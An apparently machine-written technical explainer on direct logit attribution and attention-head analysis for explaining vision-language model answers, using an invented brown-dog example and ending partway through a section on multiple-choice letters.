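# Direct logit attribution and attention-head analysis for explaining a vision-language model's answer

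## How a vision-language model arrives at an answer token

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and produces text. Given a photograph and a question, it assigns a score, or logit, to every token in its vocabulary and normally replies with the token that scores highest. Direct logit attribution explains that reply by splitting the winning score into the amounts that the model's internal components add to it. Researchers often follow it with attention-head analysis, in which they pick out attention heads, the components that copy information from one place in the input to another, and examine which parts of the image these heads draw on. Both techniques belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of neural networks through their internal computations. Researchers developed them on text-only language models before applying them to images.

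In an invented example, a photograph shows a brown dog lying beside an orange pillow, and the question is "What colour is the dog?" The right answer is "brown". The most natural wrong answer is "orange", which a model would produce if it took the colour from the pillow. Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *Understanding Multimodal LLMs*, asked LLaVA the same question about a real photograph of a dog and a pillow. LLaVA is an open-weight VLM, which means that its developers have published its weights, the numbers fixed during training that determine what the network computes.

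### From pixels to image tokens

LLaVA has about the simplest design of any VLM and appears throughout the interpretability literature. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built it by connecting the vision encoder of CLIP, a model trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors, to an existing language model, Vicuna. They first trained only the link between the two, then trained the link and the language model together, leaving the vision encoder unchanged throughout. In a follow-up, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) raised the image resolution to 336 by 336 pixels and called the result LLaVA-1.5.

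LLaVA-1.5 first crops the image to a square. Its encoder then divides the square into a 24 by 24 grid of 576 patches and computes one vector for each. Every patch can draw on every other in the encoder, so the vector for a patch of pillow may also carry information about the dog next to it. *ConvCue* (2026) likewise says that visual tokens in general each correspond to a location and may hold context from elsewhere. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how far a token can be mapped back to its pixels.

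A projector turns the encoder's vectors into image tokens, which are vectors of the same length as the ones the language model uses for words. The patch showing the dog's ear therefore enters the language model in the same format as the word "ear". In the first LLaVA, the projector was a single matrix $W$, so that $H = WZ$, where $Z$ holds the patch vectors and $H$ the image tokens. LLaVA-1.5 uses a small two-layer network instead.

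Image tokens have the same format as word embeddings, but Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, follow earlier work in holding that they have no meaning when decoded through the vocabulary. Yu and Ananiadou's measurements suggest otherwise for at least some tokens. They compared image tokens with the model's word embeddings and recorded how high the correct colour ranked, using the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right word always comes first and close to 0 if it comes far down the list. At the 20 image positions that did most to raise the probability of the colour word, the correct colour scored 0.455 and a random colour 0.013. At randomly chosen positions, the correct colour scored 0.003. The 20 positions are a favourable sample, so most image tokens may well have no meaning when decoded this way, as Neo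 and colleagues hold.

### One sequence, one running vector per position

The language model receives the image tokens and text tokens as a single sequence, usually with the image first, as *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes. Most of the sequence consists of image tokens. According to *AdaptVision* (2025), there can be up to 20 times as many image tokens as tokens in the question or in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come with every query.

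A causal mask prevents each position from attending to later positions. When the image precedes the question, the vectors at the image positions are therefore the same whatever the user asks. The question can only affect what information attention moves from those vectors to later positions.

At every position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Each layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and an MLP layer, and each part adds its output to the stream. Writing $x_i^{l}$ for the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, $o_i^{l,j}$ for the output of head $j$ and $m_i^{l}$ for the output of the MLP layer, the update is

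$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_{j} o_i^{l,j} + m_i^{l}.$$

The model normalises the stream vector, or rescales it to a standard size, before a component reads it, but adds the component's output to the unnormalised original. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) describes this "pre-normalisation" arrangement, in which each layer's MLP reads the stream after that layer's heads have written to it.

Components only add to the sum, so a component can remove information only by adding the negative of the vector that carries it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons do this, clearing space that earlier layers had filled. If a later layer cancels a vector that an earlier layer added, the sum still contains both terms, one positive and one negative.

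### What an attention head does

An attention head moves information between positions, and it has two jobs that one can study separately: where to look, and what to copy.

Query and key vectors settle where to look. The head multiplies the normalised vector at the current position by its query matrix to obtain a query $q$, and the normalised vector at each readable position $p$ by its key matrix to obtain a key $k_p$. The closer the match between query and key, the larger the attention weight:

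$$\alpha_p = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_p/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{p'} \exp(q \cdot k_{p'}/\sqrt{d})},$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

What to copy depends on two other matrices, the value matrix $W_V$ and the output matrix $W_O$. Together they turn the normalised vector $\tilde{x}_p$ at a position into a value-output vector, which is what the head would write if it attended to that position alone. The head's actual output is the average of these vectors, weighted by attention:

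$$o = \sum_{p} \alpha_p \, W_O W_V \tilde{x}_p.$$

In the photograph, a head might contribute to the answer as follows. By the end of the prompt, the residual stream encodes that the question is about a dog. The query computed from it matches the keys of the image tokens on the dog, so the head attends to those tokens, and their value-output vectors contain something that favours "brown". But a head could attend to the dog just as strongly and copy its species or posture instead, so the attention weight alone does not show which information the head copies.

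Yu and Ananiadou checked the query side of this account in LLaVA by changing the animal named in the question. The total attention weight on the 20 most important positions fell from 0.807 to 0.564. The wording of the question therefore affects where these heads attend but does not fully determine it, since more than half of their attention stayed on the same patches when the question named an animal not shown in them.

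Heads in the same layer work in parallel. Implementations usually join their results and multiply them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to giving each head its own output matrix and adding up the results, which is why one can speak of a single head's contribution. Several newer language models let groups of heads share keys and values to save memory. The equivalence holds for these models too, because each head still has its own queries, attention weights and block of the output matrix.

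An MLP layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix, applies a non-linear function and multiplies the result by another matrix (many current models add a gating step). At the end of the prompt, an MLP layer can therefore use information about the picture only if an attention head has moved it there.

### From the last vector to a word

The model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position in the sequence, so it predicts the first token of a reply from the last position of the prompt. When that first token is the answer, this position is called the answer position. The prompt must be worded carefully for the reply to start with the answer. When Liu and colleagues asked for the colour of a man's shirt, the model replied "The man is wearing a yellow shirt", whose first token is unrelated to colour. After they added the instruction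 "Answer the question using a single word or phrase", it replied "Yellow." The dog question includes the same instruction, so "brown" and "orange" are competing candidates for the first token.

Applying the update rule layer by layer gives the final vector at the answer position $T$ as a plain sum:

$$x_T^{L} = x_T^{0} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{j} o_T^{l,j} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} m_T^{l}.$$

*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) writes the same sum with each layer's attention output as one term. The LLaVA model that Yu and Ananiadou study has 32 layers with 32 heads each. With one term per head, the sum has 1,057 terms, which come from the 1,024 heads, the 32 MLP layers and the starting embedding. The starting embedding $x_T^{0}$ belongs to the last token of the prompt, which is text, so it is the same for every photograph.

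Three operations remain, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) condenses into one line. The model normalises the final vector. It multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector per vocabulary entry, and so obtains the logits. A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. With $z_w$ for the logit of token $w$ and $u_w$ for its unembedding vector,

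$$z_w = u_w \cdot \mathrm{Norm}(x_T^{L}), \qquad p_w = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_{v} e^{z_v}}.$$

Accounts of the method often leave out the final normalisation. Yu and Ananiadou's equations apply the unembedding matrix directly to the last vector, and Elhage and colleagues omit normalisation for simplicity. In the Llama family of language models, from which Vicuna descends, this step divides the vector by its root mean square and multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant. The divisor depends on the whole sum, so the size of any one head's effect on a logit depends in part on the other components' outputs. Any method of splitting a logit into contributions has to account for this dependence.

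Softmax has a property that matters for reading logits. Adding the same amount to all of them leaves every probability as it was, and for this reason, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) notes, logits have no absolute scale. Suppose that "brown" has a logit of 14 and "orange" one of 12 (invented numbers, like the photograph). The 14 means little on its own. The gap of 2 means that the model gives "brown" $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, times the probability of "orange", and it would mean the same if the logits were 114 and 112. If every other word scores far lower, the probabilities are about 88% and 12%. In general

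$$z_{\text{brown}} - z_{\text{orange}} = \log \frac{p_{\text{brown}}}{p_{\text{orange}}},$$

an identity that *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) gives as a reason to analyse logit differences.

### Models that take in the image differently

Newer open-weight models make the sum at image positions more complicated. In Qwen3-VL (Qwen Team, 2025, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*), the projector merges the features of each 2 by 2 block of patches into one image token. The model also uses a technique called DeepStack, which takes features from three intermediate levels of the vision encoder and adds them to the residual stream in the first three layers of the language model. The sum at an image position therefore includes three additional terms that don't come from the language model's attention heads or MLP layers.

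How much the extra features matter varies from model to model. In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) recoloured one object in a photograph from red to blue and fed the edited version through either the input route or the later-layer route, with the original in the other. In the original DeepStack model, editing the later-layer route changed 63% of answers about the object, and editing the input route changed 5%. In the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL, editing the input route changed 65–74% of answers, and editing the later-layer route changed none. But when the routes carried conflicting stripe patterns instead of colours, the later features switched 20% of the 32B model's answers with a sharp input image and 81% with a mildly blurred one. Models with nearly the same architecture can evidently rely on different parts of it, so a finding about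 LLaVA needs checking before anyone applies it to Qwen3-VL.

A second family of VLMs keeps the image out of the text sequence and adds cross-attention layers to the language model. In these layers, the queries come from the text, and the keys and values come from the image. DeepMind's Flamingo made the design well known. Meta's Llama 3 vision models apply a cross-attention layer after every fourth ordinary attention layer (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (OpenMOSS Team, 2026) describes a recent model with 36 ordinary attention layers and 12 cross-attention layers. The added layers still write their outputs into the residual stream at the text positions, so the final vector can still be written as a sum, with extra terms for these layers. However, a cross-attention head can attend only to image-side tokens, and its weights over them add up to 1 whatever the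 question is. Heavy attention to the image is therefore built in, whereas in LLaVA it may be informative because heads could have attended to text instead.

Most of the evidence on how individual attention heads contribute to answers comes from models that place image tokens in the text sequence. Neo and colleagues studied LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-Phi and Qwen2-VL. *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models* (2024) covers models of the same type, built on four families of language model, with 3.8 to 13 billion parameters.

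All such work requires the model's weights and intermediate vectors, which a company that sells access only to a model's replies does not provide. With these, researchers can also perform ablation, in which they replace a component's output, or some of the tokens it reads, with zero or an average and run the model again to see what changes. Neo and colleagues, for example, replaced the image tokens covering an object with an average token and checked whether LLaVA still named the object.

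## Splitting the answer's logit into contributions from heads and MLP layers

The final vector at the answer position is a sum of component outputs. The model normalises this vector and takes its dot product with a token's unembedding vector to get that token's logit. Because a dot product with a sum equals the sum of the dot products, direct logit attribution (DLA) can split the logit into one term for each attention head, one for each MLP layer and one for the starting embedding.

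### One term per component

Normalisation is the only step in the way. In the Llama family, and therefore in LLaVA, it takes the form

$$\mathrm{Norm}(x) = \frac{g \odot x}{\sigma(x)}, \qquad \sigma(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of coordinates, $g$ holds the learned constants and $\odot$ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. (Implementations add a tiny constant under the root to avoid dividing by zero.) The constants in $g$ don't depend on the input, so one can move them from the stream vector to the unembedding vector and write $\hat{u}_w = g \odot u_w$. The scale $\sigma$ does depend on the input, but after the model has run it is simply a known number. With $\sigma_T$ for its value at the answer position $T$ in that run,

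$$z_w = \frac{\hat{u}_w \cdot x_T^{0}}{\sigma_T} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{j} \frac{\hat{u}_w \cdot o_T^{l,j}}{\sigma_T} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \frac{\hat{u}_w \cdot m_T^{l}}{\sigma_T}.$$

A component with output $c$ therefore contributes

$$\mathrm{DLA}_w(c) = \frac{\hat{u}_w \cdot c}{\sigma_T}$$

to the logit of token $w$. The contribution is large if the output is long and points in roughly the same direction as $\hat{u}_w$, negative if it points away, and zero if it lies at right angles.

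For the 32-layer LLaVA model this gives 1,057 numbers per token. The starting embedding's contribution is usually of little interest. In the small models that Elhage and colleagues analysed, the direct path from embedding to logits can only reflect which words tend to follow the current word. In a VLM, the current word is the last token of the prompt, which is the same whatever the photograph shows. The contribution still varies a little between photographs because $\sigma_T$ does.

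### The difference between two logits

Researchers often apply the formula to a logit difference, the answer's logit minus a rival's, instead of to a single logit. They only need to replace $\hat{u}_w$ with the difference between two such vectors:

$$z_{\text{brown}} - z_{\text{orange}} = \sum_{c} \frac{(\hat{u}_{\text{brown}} - \hat{u}_{\text{orange}}) \cdot c}{\sigma_T}.$$

Suppose that, for the photograph of the brown dog and the orange pillow, "brown" has a logit of 14.4 and "orange" has a logit of 12.0. The two logits break down as follows (all numbers are invented).

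| Component | Added to "brown" | Added to "orange" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | +2.1 | +0.5 | +1.6 |
| Head B | +1.2 | +0.3 | +0.9 |
| All other heads | +3.4 | +3.2 | +0.2 |
| MLP layers | +7.9 | +8.3 | −0.4 |
| Starting embedding | −0.2 | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| Total | 14.4 | 12.0 | 2.4 |

The total logit difference of 2.4 means "brown" is $e^{2.4}$, or about 11, times as probable as "orange". A logit difference is the logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, so each contribution multiplies that ratio. Head A multiplies it by $e^{1.6}$, or about 5, and head B by about 2.5. The MLP layers together multiply it by 0.67, which shifts the prediction towards "orange".

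The MLP layers supply more than half of the logit for "brown", but they add even more to the logit for "orange". The "brown" column alone would therefore make them look like the main source of the answer. Taking the difference between the two logits removes contributions that raise both words, or the whole vocabulary, equally, since these don't affect which of the two words scores higher.

Contributions to a single logit are also unreliable because they can change while the model's probabilities stay the same. Adding the same vector $v$ to every unembedding vector changes every logit by the same amount, $v \cdot \mathrm{Norm}(x_T^L)$, so the probabilities don't change. But each component's contribution to the logit of "brown" changes by $(g \odot v) \cdot c / \sigma_T$. A suitable $v$ could change head A's contribution from +2.1 to −5 without altering any reply. Contributions to a logit difference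 don't change, because $v$ cancels. If a question has no natural rival answer, subtracting the average logit over the whole vocabulary also makes $v$ cancel.

A head that raises the logits of all colour words equally scores zero on the logit difference between two colours, even though it may be the reason the model answers with a colour at all. The scores therefore apply only to the pair of words being compared, and comparing the answer with a different word can change which heads score highest.

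The totals can also be misleading. Head A's 1.6 is two-thirds of the gap, but heads A and B together make up 104% of it, because the MLP layers' contribution is negative. Such percentages grow without limit as the total approaches zero. The +0.2 for "all other heads" is a sum over 1,022 heads, so it could include large contributions that cancel, such as +3 from one head and −3 from another.

### Holding the scale fixed

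With $\sigma_T$ held at its recorded value, the split is exact for that run, but it doesn't predict the effect of removing a component. Subtracting head A's 1.6 from the gap of 2.4 leaves 0.8, but $\sigma_T$ was computed from a vector that included head A's output. If the vector without that output is 5% shorter, every remaining term grows by a factor of 1/0.95, and the gap becomes 0.84.

In this case the error is small, but a component can also influence the answer through the scale alone. If a head writes a long vector at right angles to $\hat{u}_{\text{brown}} - \hat{u}_{\text{orange}}$, its contribution is zero, but it makes the final vector longer. This increases $\sigma_T$ and shrinks all the other contributions, which brings the probabilities of the two words closer together without changing their order.

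One could let the scale vary and ask how the logit difference responds when a component's output shrinks slightly. Writing $\Delta$ for the logit difference and $x$ for the final vector, and counting only the path straight to the logits, shrinking output $c$ by 1% lowers $\Delta$ by about 1% of

$$\frac{(\hat{u}_{\text{brown}} - \hat{u}_{\text{orange}}) \cdot c}{\sigma_T} - \Delta\,\frac{x \cdot c}{x \cdot x}.$$

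The first part is the DLA score, and the second corrects for the change in scale. The corrected values add up to zero over all components, because shrinking every output by 1% shrinks the whole vector by 1%, and normalisation then restores it to its former size, leaving the logits unchanged. The DLA scores add up to the logit difference, which is 2.4 in the example. So no single set of numbers can both add up to the logit difference and give the effect of small changes to each component.

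The scale is not the only reason why removal can have a different effect. As Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, sets out in a single equation, a head with output $a$ enters the logits as

$$\text{logits} = W_U\big(a + R(a)\big),$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and $R(a)$ stands for everything that later layers compute. The term $W_U a$ is the head's direct effect, which DLA measures. The term $W_U R(a)$ contains its indirect effect, which passes through later components and which DLA leaves out. Wendler omits normalisation from the equation for simplicity and describes a first-order approximation to it, like the one above, as a good one.

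Many accounts of DLA also leave out $\sigma_T$ or $g$, and the effect depends on which one is missing. Leaving out $\sigma_T$ multiplies all the scores from one run by the same factor, so the ranking of heads and their shares of the total stay the same. The omission does matter for averages and comparisons across photographs, because each photograph has its own scale. Leaving out $g$ is more serious because it changes the direction that every output is measured against, so it can change the ranking within a single run.

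### Biases, shared values and extra normalisation

LLaVA-1.5's language model has no biases, which are constant vectors that some networks add after multiplying by a matrix. In models that have them, the sum needs further terms. After combining its heads, an attention layer may add an output bias that belongs to no particular head. GPT-2 and other older models also add a vector for each token's position to the starting embedding. Their normalisation first subtracts the mean of the coordinates and finally adds a bias. Subtracting the mean doesn't complicate the split, because it can be done for each component separately. The final bias adds a constant amount to each logit.

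The language models of the Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 families have a bias in the step that computes the value vectors. With $b_V$ for this bias, and because attention weights add up to 1, a head's output becomes

$$o = \sum_p \alpha_p W_O (W_V \tilde{x}_p + b_V) = \sum_p \alpha_p W_O W_V \tilde{x}_p + W_O b_V.$$

The last term is the same wherever the head attends. A head could therefore favor "brown" over "orange" by the same small amount in every photograph, and its DLA score would include that amount. One can leave this constant in the head's score or move it to a separate bias term, but it should not count as information from the image.

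Grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values, doesn't change the formula. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, for instance, 32 heads per layer share eight sets, but the calculation still yields 32 scores per layer, and two heads that share values can have scores of opposite sign. The sharing does matter for experiments that edit the model, because changing a shared value vector changes the output of every head in the group and so can't test one head by itself.

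Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, Google's open-weight language models, require a real change to the formula. They normalise the input to each attention or MLP layer, as other models do, and then normalise its output as well before adding it to the residual stream. With $g'_l$ and $\sigma'_l$ for the constants and the scale of this extra step in attention layer $l$, a head's contribution is

$$\frac{\hat{u}_w \cdot (g'_l \odot o_T^{l,j})}{\sigma_T\,\sigma'_l}.$$

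The sum stays exact if $\sigma'_l$ is also held at its recorded value. But $\sigma'_l$ depends on the combined output of all heads in the layer, so removing one head rescales the other heads' contributions. In Llama-type models, by contrast, heads in the same layer affect one another's direct contributions only through the final scale.

Gemma 2, the language model in the VLM PaliGemma 2, also passes each logit $z$ through the function $30\tanh(z/30)$, which keeps it between −30 and 30. DLA can split the value before this step, but probabilities depend on the value after it. For example, logits of 14.4 for "brown" and 12.0 for "orange" become about 13.4 and 11.4. The gap shrinks from 2.4 to 2.0, so "brown" is about 7 times as probable as "orange" instead of 11 times.

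Qwen3-VL adds its DeepStack features only at image positions, so they add no separate terms at the answer position. They can reach that position only through attention heads, whose attribution scores already include them.

### The calculation in steps

For one photograph and one question, the procedure is as follows.

1. Run the model once, with a prompt that makes the first token of the reply the answer. At the answer position, record the starting embedding, the output of every head and MLP layer, the final stream vector and the logits.
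2. Compute $\sigma_T$ from the final stream vector.
3. Look up the unembedding vectors of the answer and the rival, subtract one from the other and multiply the result by $g$, coordinate by coordinate.
4. Take the dot product of each recorded output with this vector and divide by $\sigma_T$.
5. Add up all the terms, including any biases, and compare the total with the difference between the two logits that the model actually produced.
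6. If the totals agree, rank the components by the size of their contributions.

Step 1 usually takes some work because standard implementations process all the heads of a layer together and never compute each head's output separately. To get one head's output, one has to take its part of the concatenated head vectors and multiply it by the matching block of the output matrix.

The comparison in step 5 takes little compute and catches many mistakes. The total will be wrong if the program leaves out $g$ or an output bias, reads the wrong position, or looks up "brown" without the leading space that many vocabularies treat as part of the word. Small discrepancies are normal in models that run in 16-bit arithmetic, since rounding errors build up over a thousand terms. Agreement shows only that the contributions add up correctly, and doesn't explain why a head wrote what it did.

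The open-source library TransformerLens automates most of these steps for text models. A function in *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* (TransformerLens, 2026) takes a stack of component outputs, an answer token and, optionally, an incorrect token, and returns each component's contribution. It divides every output by the final scale recorded during the run but doesn't multiply by $g$, so the user has to load the model with an option that merges $g$ into the unembedding matrix. The documentation describes the choice of tokens as "both important and difficult" and recommends also looking at a component's effect on the whole vocabulary.

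Another function in the library lists the outputs of all heads and can add a "remainder", which is the final vector minus those outputs. The heads and remainder therefore always add up to the final vector, even if one head's output is wrong, so this sum can't replace step 5. A proper check needs separately recorded terms. A third TransformerLens function returns these for heads, MLP layers or their individual neurons, embeddings and accumulated biases. According to the documentation, these tools are built for the library's own model class and will not work with other models. For a VLM loaded in another way, researchers have to record the outputs themselves, but the arithmetic is the same.

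### Origins in text-only models

The formula comes from Elhage and colleagues, who studied models with at most two layers and no MLP layers. They multiplied a head's result by its output matrix and the unembedding matrix, and called the entry for the next token the head's "logit effect". They ignored biases and normalisation, reasoning that both can be folded into neighbouring weights, except for a scale that varies with the input.

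A year later, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, applied the approach to GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. They studied sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just as John is giving something to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". Their main measure was the logit of the right name minus the logit of the other, which averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. But the measure covers only the two names, so it can be large even when other kinds of words are also likely. The right name's average probability was only 49%, and much of the rest went to words that were neither name.

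To find the important heads, Wang and colleagues replaced a head's output with the one it produced for a sentence with three unrelated names, and let the change reach the logits only by routes that avoided other attention heads. These routes could run through later MLP layers, so what they call a direct effect is broader than what DLA measures. Three heads clearly raised the logit difference and two clearly lowered it. They then took the dot product of the heads' outputs with the names' unembedding vectors, which is DLA without the normalisation scale. For the heads that raised the difference, the more a head attended to a name, the more strongly it wrote in that name's direction, with a correlation above 0.81. They acknowledge in a footnote that omitting the normalisation leaves these products wrongly scaled. Their attempts to correct for this were complicated but gave similar correlations.

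The two heads that lowered the logit difference also attended to names, but their outputs pointed in the opposite direction. The sign of the dot product distinguishes them from the other three heads, which an attention map alone would not have done.

Researchers now also use DLA to decide which heads to modify. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) wanted text-only models to follow the system prompt when the user's message contradicted it. They used DLA to find heads through which the user's text contributed more to the first reply token than the system prompt did. In those heads, they weakened the user text's contribution and strengthened the system prompt's. On the simplest version of their test, this raised the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt from 6.8% to 83.5%. Treating all heads this way raised the rate only slightly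 further, to 83.9%, and increased the share of degenerate, repetitive replies from 0.02% to 0.29%. Their formula ignores normalisation. This doesn't affect which text contributes more within a head, but they also require the difference to exceed a fixed margin, and without the scale that margin corresponds to a different number of logits in every prompt.

### Reading a head's output against the whole vocabulary

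DLA is closely related to an older technique, the logit lens, introduced by the blogger nostalgebraist in 2020. The logit lens applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix to the residual stream after an intermediate layer, as if the model ended there, and lists the highest-scoring words. Doing this at successive layers shows how the prediction changes through the model. Elhage and colleagues say their method starts from the same observation but splits the stream into its parts instead of reading it as a whole.

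TransformerLens illustrates the logit lens with a very small model and the prompt "Why did the chicken cross the". Among some 50,000 vocabulary entries, "road" ranks 4,442nd before the first layer, 78th before the seventh, 387th before the eighth and last, and 6th at the end. The change in lens score across a layer differs from that layer's DLA contribution, because the logit lens computes a new scale for each intermediate vector, whereas DLA divides every contribution by the final scale. A layer can therefore change the lens score just by making the vector longer.

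One can also apply the logit lens to the output of a single head. If the scale stays at $\sigma_T$, the result is DLA for every token in the vocabulary, and head A's entry for "brown" minus its entry for "orange" is the +1.6 in the table. Some implementations instead normalise the head's output by itself. In a Llama-type model this gives the same ranking of tokens, because it only divides all the scores by a different number. But it scales even a tiny output up to standard size, so the scores no longer show how much the head matters.

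The full list of token scores can reveal how a component helps the model reach its answer, while the answer token's score alone shows only whether it helps. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer model on solutions to Sudoku puzzles, with one token for each way of placing a digit in a cell. They applied DLA to heads in the middle layers that attend mainly to a particular row, column or box. These heads lowered the scores of digits already present there and raised those of missing digits, in line with the rules of Sudoku.

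The results are not always this readable. An early head may write a vector that later layers transform before it affects the output, and the words closest to that vector can look arbitrary. The head's DLA score still correctly measures its direct contribution, but the word list is a poor guide to what the head does.

### Head Pursuit

A list of words from one prompt may also reflect that prompt more than the head. *Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) therefore analyzes each head's outputs over a whole dataset. It looks for a small set of unembedding vectors whose weighted sums can approximate all of these outputs. The algorithm first picks the token whose unembedding vector best matches the outputs across all prompts. It then fits the outputs as closely as it can with that vector, subtracts the fit and searches the remainder for the next token. The paper points out that the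 logit lens is equivalent to one step of this procedure on one example.

When the language model Mistral-7B was given trivia questions, the first five tokens for one head were "December", "July", "April", "October" and "February". Another head's tokens were nationalities, and a third's were numbers. The plain logit lens produced noisier and more repetitive lists. To find the heads for a chosen topic, the method searches only words on that topic and ranks heads by how much of the variation in their outputs these words explain.

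Basile and colleagues tested the ranking by reversing the sign of the selected heads' outputs. Reversing the top eight heads for country names, 0.8% of all heads in the model, made answers that were countries noticeably worse, while other answers declined more gradually. Reversing eight or more heads chosen with the logit lens damaged both kinds of answer equally. Reversing randomly chosen heads, with the same number from each layer as in the selected set, had no significant effect.

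A second test, on toxic text, showed a less clear advantage. Reversing 32 heads cut toxic replies to 49% of their original number on one benchmark and 66% on another, compared with 68% and 71% for heads chosen with the logit lens. With only eight heads, the logit lens did slightly better on the first benchmark (81% against 83%). Reading heads over a dataset therefore seems to help most in isolating a narrow topic. As Basile and colleagues note, the test also doesn't isolate direct effects, because reversing a head changes the input to all later layers.

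Head Pursuit and DLA can disagree about the same head without either being wrong. Colour words may explain much of the variation in a head's output across thousands of photographs, even if the head contributes nothing to the logit for "brown" in this one. The share of variation explained also has no sign, so a head that consistently suppresses colour words can rank as high as one that promotes them. For the trivia questions, Head Pursuit averaged each head's output over all tokens of the prompt, while DLA uses only the output at the answer position.

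## Choosing the answer token, the rival token and the position to explain

Before computing DLA scores, a researcher has to choose the answer token, the rival token and the position in the sequence, and the scores apply only to that combination.

### Open one-word answers

A vocabulary usually has several entries for the same word. "Brown", "brown" and "brown" with a leading space are separate tokens with separate unembedding vectors. Which one a model writes depends on the prompt and the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. If the model divides its probability among them, an attribution for one token explains only part of the answer.

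The wording of the prompt can partly prevent a model from spreading its probability over several forms of the same answer. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla, a text-only language model with 70 billion parameters. They ended each prompt with "Answer: (" so that the model would favour the bare letter over several nearly identical tokens. When they labelled the options with numbers instead, Chinchilla spread its probability over several forms of the numeral and the number word, and they had to score these forms together.

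DLA can also treat the spellings as a group. If $V$ is the set of spellings and $\pi_v$ is the share of the group's probability that goes to spelling $v$, then

$$\log \sum_{v \in V} e^{z_v} = \sum_{v \in V} \pi_v z_v - \sum_{v \in V} \pi_v \log \pi_v.$$

The first sum on the right is a weighted average of logits, so DLA can split it as usual, using the same weighted average of the unembedding vectors. The last term can't be attributed to any component, but it is small (at most 0.69 for two spellings). The shares $\pi_v$ come from the model's own run, so holding them fixed has the same drawback as holding the final scale fixed.

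A rarer word such as "turquoise" may take two or three tokens. Its log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and each token has its own position and scale. The first token usually matters most, because the later ones only complete the spelling. But "light blue" and "light green" share their first token, so at the answer position the contrast between them is exactly zero for every component. The model predicts each token from the position before it, so the logits that separate "blue" from "green" are one position later, at "light". Head outputs recorded at "blue" would explain the word that follows it.

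### The choice of rival

For the photograph of the brown dog and the orange pillow, one could ask why the model didn't answer "orange", why it didn't answer "black", or why it named a colour at all. The figures below are invented. Heads A and B are from the earlier example, and head C is one of its "other heads". The average is over the whole vocabulary.

| Head | "brown" | "orange" | "black" | Average token | "brown" − "orange" | "brown" − "black" | "brown" − average |
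|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2.1 | +0.5 | +1.9 | +0.3 | +1.6 | +0.2 | +1.8 |
| B | +1.2 | +0.3 | +0.1 | +0.2 | +0.9 | +1.1 | +1.0 |
| C | +1.4 | +1.3 | +1.3 | −0.6 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +2.0 |

Head A ranks first against "orange", but it raises "black" almost as much as "brown", so it may carry something like "dark coat" rather than the exact colour. Head B ranks first against "black". Head C raises all three colours about equally and ranks first only against the average token, which suggests that it helps make the answer a colour.

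Lieberum and colleagues faced the same choice with the letters A to D. They subtracted the average logit of the four letters because they wanted to know how Chinchilla picks the right option. Subtracting the average logit of the whole vocabulary would also have kept components that separate the four letters from all other tokens, which bear on how the model comes to reply with a letter. They add that a full investigation would need to address both questions.

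All these contrasts come from a single run of the model, so reporting several takes almost no extra work. Someone who tries many rivals and reports only one can easily end up favouring a particular head. Choosing the rival beforehand is safer, for instance by using the answer that a specific mistake would produce, such as "orange" here.

### Yes or no

A yes/no question has only one natural rival token, but a model may lean towards "yes" whatever the picture shows. A head's contribution to the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits then includes its share of that bias. VLMs can have a similar bias between option letters. In *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), the tested models chose the letters in balanced proportions on easy questions, but on hard ones at least one model fell back on "A", even when the order of the letters was reversed.

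A second photograph helps to separate the two influences. Suppose the question is "Is there a dog in the picture?" and one head adds 1.5 to the difference when there is a dog and 1.4 when there isn't. Another head adds 1.2 with the dog and −0.9 without it. The first head ranks higher on the photograph of the dog, but its score changes by only 0.1 between the two photographs, while the second head's changes by 2.1. The photographs should be as similar as possible apart from the dog, since any other difference can also change the scores.

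### Multiple-choice letters

If option B is "brown", the model has to select brown as the answer and also match it to its letter. A head can raise the logit of "B" by doing only the matching.

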